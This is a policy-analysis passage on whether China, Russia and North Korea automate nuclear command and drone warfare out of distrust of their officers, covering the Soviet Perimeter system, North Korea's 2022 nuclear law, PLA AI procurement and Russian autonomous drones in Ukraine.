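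The boldest Chinese forecasts go well beyond the assurances in PLA Daily. Hu and Sun (2021) expect autonomous drones and small swarms to fight increasingly outside human control by around the 2050s. Later, they expect general AI to command whole formations and plan operations independently. Pang Hongliang, of China's National Defence University, suggested in 2018 that robotic forces could make escalation between great powers easier to manage, because such wars could take place at sea or in deserts, far from large populations. Some writers in Bresnick's sample feared that these forces would make escalation harder to manage.

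The Russian and Chinese leaderships both have reason to distrust their generals, so distrust alone doesn't explain why their writers differ. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that Chinese writers may be more ambitious because China is a rising power. Chinese writers see AI as an opportunity, while Russian writers tend to see it as a threat and fit it into older ideas about nuclear deterrence and military balance. On this reading, conservatism explains much of Russia's restraint. It gives Russia its own reason to keep people in command, but that reason has no particular connection with autocracy.

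Whether Russia keeps humans in control of lethal force may also depend on what the United States does. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian and Chinese writers compare their militaries with American forces, and they expect a change in American thinking to affect both countries. Some of the Russian writers they cite acknowledge the dangers of an AI arms race but still consider military AI essential, because they believe a country that falls behind will lose its security and independence.

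## Nuclear command as a test of what rulers will delegate

In nuclear command, governments have had to decide what to build, knowing that one mistake could destroy them, whereas writers in military journals can recommend automation without facing the consequences. A ruler with nuclear weapons fears that a subordinate will launch them without permission or that a machine will launch them in error. He also fears that an enemy will kill him or cut his communications before he can order retaliation. If he alone can order a launch, an enemy has a reason to strike him first, but if a subordinate or machine can launch without him, he has to trust it not to do so too early.

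Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch on command and must never launch by accident or without authority. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls this the "always-never dilemma" and cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who considers it effectively impossible to guarantee both.

Disobedience is also most dangerous in nuclear forces, whether an officer launches without orders or refuses a genuine one. A ruler who wants machines because he distrusts his officers should want them most in these forces, while a ruler who fears force he did not order should be most reluctant to delegate there. The evidence comes from very few cases, chiefly a Soviet command system, a North Korean law and a handful of promises, but some of it concerns choices that a government made in secret.

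### How the Soviet Perimeter system worked

Soviet specialists doubted that their forces would survive an American attack well enough to retaliate. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed former Soviet planners for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a US Defense Department study. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told them that leaders who really understood Soviet missiles and communications did not believe these could survive an attack and respond effectively, if at all.

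The alternative was launch on warning, which means firing after detecting an enemy's launch but before the warheads arrive. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described the timing to Hines and colleagues. Satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviet military did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had established the missiles' course, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. Moscow needed 13 seconds to send an order to every launch site, and the Soviet missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. On these figures, the leadership had less than 13 minutes to decide whether to fire.

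Soviet engineers devised Perimeter in the 1970s to ensure retaliation even if the leaders delayed a launch and were killed. The fullest early account is *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a newspaper article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. American officials corroborated key details.

In Blair's account, the General Staff activates the system in a crisis by sending a message from its underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker about 40 miles to the south. The message contains part of the unlock codes that stop lower ranks from launching missiles on their own. Without it, the bunker cannot launch any missiles. Korobushin also said the system was off in normal times.

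Once active, the system looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it had sensors for light, radiation, seismic shocks and pressure. If they registered an explosion, the system checked whether it was still in contact with the General Staff. It then waited for an order to stop. Accounts of how long it waited range from about 15 minutes to an hour. If no order came, the authority to launch passed to duty officers in an underground bunker.

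Daily Kos' *If you would understand anything, observe its beginning and its development* (2009) describes these officers in an interview with a writer whose book is about the system. Three or four of them sat in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist. They could launch only after confirming that someone had switched the system on, that they had lost all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes.

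They would send the order through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting launch signals directly to the nuclear missiles below. Blair writes that these missiles, including mobile ones on trucks, would then fire without any action by their local crews.

The Soviet military tried this on 13 November 1984. The radio station sent its order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within range of a heavy missile in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and the missile took off towards a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence saw only two launches 40 minutes apart. The test showed that the relay worked, but it did not show what the people in the bunker had to decide.

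Perimeter removed the missile crews' judgement from the process and left at most a few officers in one bunker with any say. Its conditions also gave some protection against a coup, because plotters who cut the Kremlin's telephone lines would have met one of them but could hardly have faked a nuclear attack at the same time. The system offered no protection against the General Staff itself. Blair claims that the General Staff already had custody of all the codes for an all-out attack, so Soviet political leaders trusted the most senior generals with far more than they trusted a missile crew.

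### Whether a person made the final decision

Participants disagree about how much of Perimeter was automatic. Surikov said he and his subordinates designed a fully automatic trigger, known as the Dead Hand, to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. His institute's director approved it, as did Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently when he was chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

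Korobushin had given the interviewers a different account nine months earlier. He said that the Dead Hand was in place and would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button, even if an attack destroyed all the command centres and killed all the leaders. Blair's account falls between the two. He describes a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest is automated, so people would be present but would not exercise any judgement.

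Surikov's version is more believable because he was describing the failure of his own project, which a proud engineer has little reason to invent. Korobushin was answering a question about an American directive associated with plans to strike the Soviet leadership early in a war, and he wanted to convince an American that such a strike would have been futile. He may also have meant only that nobody in the Kremlin would need to push a button. The records of both interviews come from notes, which may not give the key phrases exactly.

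Other evidence also suggests that the Soviets left the decision to retaliate to people. In the early 1980s Valery Yarynich, a Soviet specialist in nuclear command, visited the bunkers where, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), a handful of duty officers might one day make that decision. The author in the Daily Kos interview says that the Soviets drew up plans to let computers decide without these officers, but dropped the plans as too risky. Horowitz and colleagues agree that a person would probably have remained in the loop. But they note that some former officials denied that the Soviet Union ever deployed a dead hand, and that it is unclear whether those officials meant only the fully automatic version.

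If Surikov is right, the rejection is better evidence of a regime's own motives than anything in PLA Daily or the Russian journals, because the decision was secret, no foreign government had asked for it, and it meant retaliation could fail if an officer lost his nerve. But the motive seems to have been fear of a machine's mistake, and nobody in these accounts mentions a coup. A party official approved the automatic trigger and two soldiers stopped it, which also suggests professional caution more than a ruler's anxiety about his position.

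Leaving the decision to a duty officer also posed little risk to the leadership. By the time he had to choose, the leaders would probably be dead, so his refusal could no longer harm them. An automatic launch caused by a fault, however, would have killed them while they were still in power. A ruler could therefore accept an officer's judgement in that bunker but not in a tank regiment near the capital.

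### Delegation as a way to avoid haste

Horowitz and colleagues point out that secrecy seems to defeat the purpose of a doomsday machine, because an enemy who doesn't know about it cannot fear it. Yarynich called Perimeter's secrecy "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today. But the system may have had another purpose. In a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet specialist, Zheleznyakov, said that its designers wanted to restrain Soviet leaders, or, as Zheleznyakov put it, to "cool down all these hotheads". A leader who knew that his country could retaliate after his death had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning.

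On this account, the leadership delegated a decision it might not live to make so that it could better make one that was still in its hands. The delegation applied only in a crisis, after the General Staff had agreed to it, and ended if contact resumed. This is quite different from letting a machine choose whom to attack in an ordinary battle.

Ambiguous warnings were a real danger. In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought there was about an even chance that the attack was real, but he told his superiors, correctly, that the system had malfunctioned.

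Petrov could not launch anything, but his case shows how much an operator's judgement can matter to a regime that doesn't try to encourage it. The regime gave him little reason to act on his own judgement again, since his superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook properly.

A machine can also mislead a ruler who keeps the decision for himself. The KGB developed a program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched the leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike. The program then strengthened that belief. In 1983, Moscow allegedly put forces on higher alert during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

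VRYAN is a historical example of the false reporting that Lim fears in Xi's army. Central control over the final order does not correct false reports. Many Soviet leaders were engineers, which may even have made them trust VRYAN's numbers more.

Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general, said in an interview relayed by the blog Russian Defense Policy that Perimeter was still working and that Russia had improved it. He said it could launch only the missiles that survived an enemy first strike, and that there would be few of them.

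### What Washington delegated

American leaders shared the fear of sudden destruction. Blair says their answer involved "less technical gadgetry" but distributed authority more widely. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, US commanders had advance permission to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions resemble those on Perimeter's checklist.

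This comparison is the best evidence from nuclear command for the substitution thesis. Facing similar problems, a democracy delegated to generals, while an autocracy built an apparatus that bypassed most of its officers. Both systems, however, combined human decisions with automation. The Soviet system still needed the General Staff to switch it on and, on most accounts, a few officers to complete the launch. The United States built a network designed to transmit a launch order, once someone had initiated it, even if an attack then destroyed the command centres. Two countries are too few to show that distrust caused the difference, since Soviet doubts about whether missiles and communications would survive would have encouraged automation under any government.

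### North Korea's promise of an automatic strike

In September 2022 North Korea published a law containing the kind of threat that the Soviet Union had kept secret. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. But if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance".

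Here a ruler's fear for his regime pushes him to delegate. South Korea and the United States have rehearsed operations to eliminate the North Korean leadership, and the law is meant to convince them that killing Kim would not save them from his missiles. Kim could not make that threat if he insisted on approving every launch himself.

The word "automatically" may mean only that no new order from Kim is necessary, and it does not establish that a machine would launch anything. Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst cited in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thinks the wording may indicate that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim were dead. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, interprets it as a commitment to automate command and control at lower levels of authority, and warns that this could make a crisis less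 stable. Either missile commanders with sealed orders or a computer could carry out an operation plan decided in advance.

The law also changed the formal chain of command. According to APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, a 2013 law had given the decision to use nuclear weapons to the supreme commander of the army. The 2022 law gives it to the president of state affairs and creates a command organisation to assist him. Kim holds both titles, and APLN expects the new organisation's role to be nominal. If so, it would be unlikely to take over in his absence. North Korea keeps secret who would.

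Kim has good reason to keep secret who or what would launch nuclear weapons after his death. An official with that authority would hold a power that nobody else in the country has, and plotters would want him on their side. Plotters could not recruit a machine, but Kim would still have to trust the people who ran it.

North Korea's published clause also has a lower threshold than the Soviet Perimeter system, which required evidence of nuclear explosions. The clause requires only that an attack endanger the command system, so a conventional missile strike on a headquarters could meet it, and perhaps even a cyberattack. In the first hour of a war, a commander who lost contact with Pyongyang might not know whether the leadership was under attack or a cable had failed. APLN warns that the provision increases the risk of nuclear use through accident, miscalculation or miscommunication.

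The law is weak evidence of what North Korea has built. North Korea wrote it partly for foreigners, and the threat can deter them whether or not an automatic system exists. The Korea Economic Institute's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* suggests that the regime also wanted to look like a responsible nuclear power and reassure China and Russia. Horowitz and colleagues explain why such a threat is hard to prove. A driver in a game of chicken can show his opponent that he won't swerve by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, but a government cannot easily show a foreign rival what its software will do. North Korea made its nuclear policy formally harder to reverse by writing it into the constitution in September 2023, but this did not show who or what would give the order.

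### China's warheads and the pressure of time

China has traditionally relied on a much simpler form of central control. The Central Military Commission has to authorise the use of warheads, and in peacetime China has stored most of them apart from its missiles, so that a brigade commander cannot launch them on his own. For a leader who has purged most of his top generals, separate storage is more dependable than a commissar's report on their loyalty.

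The arrangement also makes it harder for China to retaliate. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its forces must be able to survive an attack and then respond. Moving warheads from storage to their missiles takes time, and an enemy might destroy the storage sites or the roads out of them. Missile submarines avoid this problem by carrying their warheads to sea, but then the commission must rely on a captain it cannot always reach, or on technical locks. In recent years the Pentagon has reported that China is building new missile silos and moving towards launch on warning, which the PLA calls "early warning counterstrike". Launch on warning requires missiles with warheads already fitted and a decision within minutes.

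Horowitz and colleagues, citing the analyst Lora Saalman, report that American officials worry mainly about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more that their warning systems will miss a real attack. China has invested in AI decision-support systems partly to reduce this risk.

How sure an officer should be before reporting an attack depends on how his government weighs a missed attack against a false report. If it considers them equally bad, he should report an attack when he thinks it more likely than not. If it considers a missed attack three times as bad, he should report one whenever he puts the chance above 25 per cent. Petrov put the chance at about half, so an officer with the same doubts who followed the second rule would have told his leaders that missiles were coming.

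In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought that Chinese enthusiasm for AI in decision-making might make officials prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Yuan's more recent account is more reassuring, because it describes Chinese analysts who stress human intervention in nuclear command. Both could be true, since analysts may insist that a person give the order while the leadership buys software that leaves that person little time or reason to doubt its warnings.

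### Promises of human control

At their summit in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, describes the agreement as an answer to the fear that leaders will let a machine decide whether or how to start a nuclear war. The agreement was close to the pledge NSCAI had recommended three years earlier.

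Xi gave up very little by agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He already wanted that decision for himself, and nobody abroad can inspect Chinese command software to see whether he has kept his word. His promise is weak evidence that China would accept a limit that went against its interests, but it is still a sign that American and Chinese interests can overlap. Horowitz (2026) treats it as an example of what rivals can agree on when both fear an accidental war.

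The 2024 agreement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the machines that inform it. A Chinese leader could comply by approving, within a few minutes, a recommendation that software had prepared from data he could not check. American policy goes further on paper, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

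Russia has not clearly matched these promises. Horowitz lists the United States, Britain, France and China, but not Russia, as the countries that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Britain, France and the United States set out their position in a joint paper in 2022.

Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Putin updated in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. This rule centralizes control, and a president who ordered Perimeter switched on in a crisis could say he had obeyed it, because he had made his decision in advance.

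Some Russian weapons projects also suggest less reliance on operators' judgement. Putin announced in 2018 that Russia was developing an unmanned underwater vehicle with a large nuclear charge. In theory this weapon, Poseidon, could wait near an enemy's coast for years. Analysts have disputed how close it is to deployment, though Putin claimed a successful test in October 2025. Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. By contrast, the American general responsible for nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he wanted the new B-21 to have a crew because he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

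### Insecure arsenals and cautious militaries

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green explain these differences mainly by how confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack. A state whose forces would survive gains little from automation, which also creates new risks of failure. A state that expects to lose its leaders or missiles in the first hour may accept those risks and automate its early warning, deploy unmanned weapons with greater endurance or adopt a more automatic launch procedure. The theory would explain why Soviet planners built Perimeter and why Pyongyang threatens an automatic strike.

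A democracy under pressure might also see reasons to automate nuclear command, since the motive is not specific to autocracy. In 2019 two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to keep its deterrent credible. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) weighs their proposal against the case for caution, including the lack of data from real nuclear wars to train such a system. The US government has not adopted the idea.

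Horowitz and colleagues also mention a political motive. A regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Horowitz's 2026 article adds that an autocrat may fear that soldiers who secretly oppose him will disobey an order to launch, and that having fewer people between him and the missile centralizes his control. Such a ruler may at first be suspicious of AI because he does not want to delegate, but his distrust of his own people could lead him to accept more dangerous uses of it than a democratic leader would.

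But the same article explains why danger can make governments more careful. Militaries have little use for a warning system that might mistake sunlight for a missile, and leaders want to choose for themselves whether a war escalates. Horowitz thinks even a government that fears a decapitation strike is less likely than theory might suggest to automate its warning system completely, because militaries increasingly understand how algorithms fail.

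Horowitz argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and judge it more accurately once they have experience. He thinks nuclear forces are most at risk early on, when leaders are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system whose faults they have not yet found. Very slow technical progress could be fairly safe because militaries would consider the system unready, and fast progress might remove many faults before anyone relied on it. Horowitz admits there is not yet enough evidence to test these ideas.

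The Soviet case gives some support to both arguments. The Soviet Union was unsure it could retaliate, so it built a system that could fire most of its missiles without their crews. Fear of error then seems to have stopped it from removing the last officers. An insecure arsenal alone would not easily explain why Akhromeev rejected the automatic trigger in the mid-1980s, when Soviet fear of an American first strike was still strong.

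Distrust of officers is harder to isolate as a motive because the autocracies in these examples were also the states that worried most about surviving an attack. China may eventually help separate the two motives. As its arsenal grows and becomes harder to destroy, it will have less military reason to take risks with automation. If Xi automated nuclear command anyway, distrust of his generals would become a more likely explanation. If he kept people in the chain despite that distrust, the substitution thesis would have failed in a case where it should apply most strongly.

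### Why drones may be different

Rulers' reluctance to automate nuclear launches is a poor guide to what they will do with drones. A mistaken nuclear launch could end the regime within the hour, but a drone that destroys the wrong truck is unlikely to threaten anyone in the capital, and the government can deny the strike, blame the enemy or pay compensation. Fear of error seems to have preserved the duty officer's role in Perimeter, but it gives rulers much less reason to keep a human operator in control of a drone.

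The number of decisions also matters. A ruler can reserve every decision to use a nuclear weapon for himself because he expects to make very few of them, or none. He cannot approve thousands of drone attacks a day, so he must choose between trusting officers and trusting machines with those decisions, a choice he can largely avoid in nuclear command.

Drone developers also have data that nuclear planners lack. Nobody has a dataset of real nuclear attacks to train a machine on, and even one failure would be unacceptable. Drone units collect footage from every mission, and developers can correct a fault the following week. If Horowitz is right that experience brings trust into line with performance, militaries should learn to trust autonomous drones long before autonomous nuclear command, and they would have less reason to keep human operators for the drones.

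The human control that nuclear states defend is mostly control by central leaders. Soviet designers worked to ensure that missile crews could not stop a launch, and Xi's agreement with Biden does not cover junior officers' judgement. A government could keep the same kind of control over drones and still leave nobody able to call off an individual attack.

Drones may weaken restraint in nuclear command. Horowitz describes how unmanned aircraft and better image recognition could help an enemy track mobile missile launchers, although he doubts that tracking alone would let the enemy destroy them all. Faster conventional warfare could also make leaders afraid of losing before they have time to think about nuclear weapons. A government that feared losing its launchers, or losing a war that quickly, would have more reason to adopt launch on warning or to delegate launch authority in advance. A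 ruler who uses autonomous weapons freely in conventional war could therefore push a rival to loosen its nuclear controls, even though the ruler's own survival depends on those controls.

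## What the two militaries buy and use

What an army buys and uses in battle is better evidence of its intentions than what its military writers recommend, because it may never build the weapons they propose. For China, which is at peace, the evidence comes from the thousands of requests the PLA publishes for companies to develop technology for it. Russia hides most of its purchases, but Ukrainian engineers take apart the Russian drones that come down in Ukraine.

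### What the PLA asked companies to build

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. All three work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used keyword searches and a language model to pick out the requests from a larger set, had a model translate them, and read a large subset themselves.

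Their report covers requests for decision-support systems, target recognition, surveillance, communications, cyber operations and propaganda. Some requests are for routine work, such as predicting fog at sea. Others are surprisingly explicit, including several for deepfake systems and for tools to interfere with satellite communications.

Most budgets were small, and companies often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was trying out many prototypes without expecting much from any one. They found no requests for major weapon systems.

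Published contracts from the same two years were also small. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded by the PLA. The 2,090 notices that gave a value added up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. A contract of that size might pay for a prototype, but not for equipping many brigades.

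### Decision support and autonomous attack

Probasco and colleagues did not count how many requests concern autonomous attack and how many concern decision support, because some requests were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. They also left out most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which CSET plans to analyse separately. Autonomous attack would be most likely to appear in those requests, so their report can't show that the PLA prefers decision support to autonomous attack.

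The requests it does cover mostly concern the stages before an attack. American doctrine divides targeting into finding a target, fixing its location, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests dealt with finding, fixing and tracking, and a few with assessing damage. Some were closer to the attack, such as those for technology to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter and help torpedoes home in on targets. The same software could work in a missile that an officer had aimed at a particular ship or in one that selected among several ships by itself.

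One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues do not say whether the aircraft would be armed or how many people would run the system. If one operator spent 30 seconds approving each drone's attack, approving 80 attacks would take 40 minutes. For the drones to strike together, a commander would need many more operators or would have to approve the attack as a whole.

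The PLA also asked for networks to connect unmanned swarms and for algorithms to counter jamming. Better links would let a person stop an attack. But drones in a swarm also need links to share information, so these requests are weak evidence that the PLA wants to keep operators involved.

An older study, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, did count contracts by task. It examined 343 contracts related to AI and autonomy that PLA units and state-owned arms companies awarded between April and November 2020. Of these, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles and 63 were for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Only 15 were for command and control, and 14 were for automatic target recognition. The few command projects that CSET could examine in detail seemed to support human decisions rather than replace them.

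A member of the CSET team wrote in an op-ed, *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, that China did not appear focused on lethal autonomous weapons. The contracts only modestly support this conclusion. Vehicles were the largest category, and CSET found it hard to tell remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones. Suppliers called nearly all of them "intelligent", regardless of what they could do.

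One of these suppliers, Shandong Hie-Tech, advertised software that lets a drone lock on to a moving vehicle and find it again after it disappears behind cover. The Chinese navy awarded the company a contract for drones and supporting equipment in June 2020, but CSET does not say whether the contract included this software. Chinese companies also advertise the ASN-301, a copy of Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on radars it detects, without an operator choosing each one. This kind of simple autonomy has therefore been available to the PLA for years.

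PLA-linked research goes further than the PLA's known purchases. CSET notes in its summary of the 2020 contracts that some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, while laboratories affiliated with the military worked on target recognition and fire control that could be used in them. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research into drone swarms that would strike with minimal human oversight in city fighting, particularly in Taiwan. Neither account is evidence that the PLA has bought such a swarm.

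### From a request to a weapon in service

A request for proposals is good evidence of what a military unit wants, because the unit writes it for companies that need accurate requirements. But a request shows only that the unit had a need, some money and permission to ask. A company still has to build something that works, and the PLA then has to test it, buy it in quantity and train soldiers to use it.

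Many requests probably never lead to a contract. More than two-thirds of the requests in the larger sample would have no published award even if every award notice that McFaul and colleagues collected matched a different request. Some of these requests may have led to secret contracts, and a set of notices from early 2023 is missing. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs to scout for threats and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. State media had shown armed robot dogs in earlier drills, which does not prove that they are in regular service.

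Probasco and colleagues acknowledge in their report that the requests do not show whether the PLA adopted any of the resulting systems. They made a stronger claim in Foreign Affairs, writing that the PLA "is delivering" and describing its work on swarms that identify, track and coordinate attacks on an enemy. Outsiders cannot easily check which account is more accurate. The requests are no longer online, and CSET does not cite individual ones because they are sensitive. Nouwens considers it impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

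Public requests also exclude classified work, and the PLA published these largely to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry. A secret programme for a fully autonomous missile could exist without appearing in the CSET sample. Progress may also be slower than the number of requests suggests. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick doubts whether the PLA has enough people with the technical skills to build world-class systems.

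### Whether AI will replace weak officers

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) draw a political conclusion from this research in *China's AI Arsenal*, the Foreign Affairs article that Lim disputes. They write that China's civilian and military leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and fear that it could not keep up in a fast-changing war. Decision-support systems might help make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience. They add that the PLA "may be tempted" to use these systems "as alternatives to its weak, inexperienced officer corps".

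This version of the substitution thesis concerns officers' competence rather than their loyalty, and the article does not mention coups. Software that proposes better plans would help a slow officer but would not restrain one who was plotting a coup.

The requests give little direct evidence that the PLA buys these systems because it distrusts its officers, and Probasco and colleagues quote none in which the PLA gives this reason. They also point out that many militaries, including those of the United States, Israel and Ukraine, want such systems, so distrust is not needed to explain the purchases. The requests in their report come from 2023 and 2024, before the Party expelled He Weidong and Miao Hua or began investigating Zhang Youxia, so the dates don't fit a reaction to the latest purges. The PLA's older complaints about poorly trained officers would explain the purchases better.

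Lim contrasts the thesis with PLA Daily's promise that commanders will make the final decision, and concludes that the PLA's purchases diverge from its internal messaging. They diverge less than he suggests, because a decision-support system advises a commander, which is the role PLA Daily gives to AI. The purchases would conflict with the messaging if the systems left the commander no time or means to reject a recommendation, but Probasco and colleagues describe no request that is clearly for such a system.

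Some of the requested systems would do more to help the leadership than to replace its subordinates. The PLA asked for software that predicts unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. This software does not depend on reports from frightened officers, which partly addresses Lim's worry about false data. But Xi could learn little from it about the state of his own brigades, and Bresnick and colleagues warn that an enemy could distort its predictions by flooding social media with false signals. Probasco and colleagues add that decision-support systems can centralise command over many weapons, especially autonomous ones. A ruler may value centralised command more than better advice for his colonels.

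The PLA also wants software to monitor people. One request was for a system to score personnel by the number and severity of the dangerous websites they had registered on, and to give early warning about them. Another was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people for gambling, gaming and use of software that gets around censorship. Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians, but they think some of the systems may be meant to detect threats from within the PLA. If so, the PLA is responding to distrust of its people by keeping them and monitoring them more closely, as the Russian defence ministry does with its database of drone pilots' footage.

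### How a drone finishes an attack alone

Russia's drones have attacked real targets in Ukraine under heavy jamming, so their use provides evidence of a kind that Chinese procurement cannot. Many of them rely on terminal autonomy, meaning they steer themselves on the final approach to the target. A typical attack by the Lancet, which circles until it has a target and then crashes into it, shows how the operator and the drone divide the work.

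A reconnaissance drone spots a Ukrainian armoured vehicle. The Lancet's operator flies his drone towards it by radio and watches through the drone's camera. He decides the vehicle is worth attacking and marks it on his screen. Until then a person has made every important decision, and the operator can still turn the drone away.

As the Lancet descends, a jammer or a hill may cut its link to the operator. The software then compares each new camera image with earlier ones to find the patch that best matches the marked vehicle, and steers to keep that patch in the centre of the view. It only identifies which object the operator marked, and does not check whether the vehicle is Ukrainian or whether medics have just reached it.

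The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that the Lancet-3's lock-on mode had faults in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris that nobody had chosen as a target. An operator who had lost the link could not have corrected the mistake.

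A drone used in this way is not an autonomous weapon system by the usual definition, because a person selects the target. But it does not fully meet the standard of meaningful human control, because nobody can stop the attack once the link is lost. This matters more the longer the drone flies alone. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, long enough for a car to drive into its path. If it loses the link ten kilometres from the target, the operator's information is six minutes old when it strikes.

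### The V2U and the missing operator

The V2U, another Russian attack drone, appears to select its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) said it first saw the drone at a public event in Kazan in September 2024. The HUR released details on 9 June 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

The HUR found a Chinese minicomputer inside the V2U, built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* reports that the HUR concluded the drone could identify and attack targets without human intervention. The V2U had only one satellite-navigation module, which the HUR took as a sign that Ukrainian jamming had made satellite navigation too unreliable. The drone probably navigates by comparing its camera images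 with stored pictures of the terrain. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that it also carries LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

If these accounts are right, the most important difference between a V2U attack and a Lancet attack is how the target is chosen. Someone loads the V2U's terrain pictures and decides where to send it. The drone then searches the area, picks out an object that its software recognises as a target, and dives, and the person who launched it may never see what it hit.

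Investigators disagree about whether an operator can intervene. In June 2025 the HUR reported that an operator could also fly the drone manually through its camera. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* describes the modem used for this, which has a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian technical analysis of intercepted V2Us that found no communication parts that could support operator control. Russian engineers may have removed the modem from later versions, or crews may fit it only for some missions. Even with the modem, the link would work only where the Ukrainian network had coverage.

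CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. Besides the missing parts, it cites drones that flew where jamming prevented communication, selected targets independently, and seemed to coordinate in groups by recognising markings on one another. This is stronger evidence than a processor alone, which shows what a drone could compute but not what it did in a particular attack. But almost all of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has reasons to emphasise the danger of Russian drones and the foreign parts inside them.

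The V2U is also a test of the Russian defence ministry's assurances that the commander makes the final decision. If nobody sees the target, the officer who orders a launch decides only where to send the weapon and what kind of thing it should attack. The ministry could call that human control. The arrangement would keep the launch under central control but remove the operator's judgement from the attack.

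### What the recovered Shaheds show

Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed drone, the Geran-2, has usually worked like a slow cruise missile. Its crew enters the coordinates of a fixed target and launches it. No operator has to steer the drone or supervises its flight after that, but a person still chooses the target.

In mid-2025 the HUR described a downed Geran-2 that contained an Nvidia Jetson computer and had better equipment for processing and transmitting video. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* says the computer is "believed" to allow target recognition and guidance in the last part of the flight. At about the same time, a Ukrainian military official claimed that another variant, the MS001, identified targets by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* treats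 this as an allegation.

The new parts could increase or reduce human control, and the hardware alone does not show how Russian crews use them. An operator with a working video link could steer a Geran-2 away from a hospital, which nobody could do with the older model. But a drone with target recognition and no link could leave its coordinates to attack something nobody had chosen.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells these modules to students, developers and start-ups and does not make them available in Russia, but they reach Russia anyway. A government can now use commercial hardware to give a drone enough computing power to recognise vehicles, so a shortage of suitable computers is unlikely to keep people in control for long.

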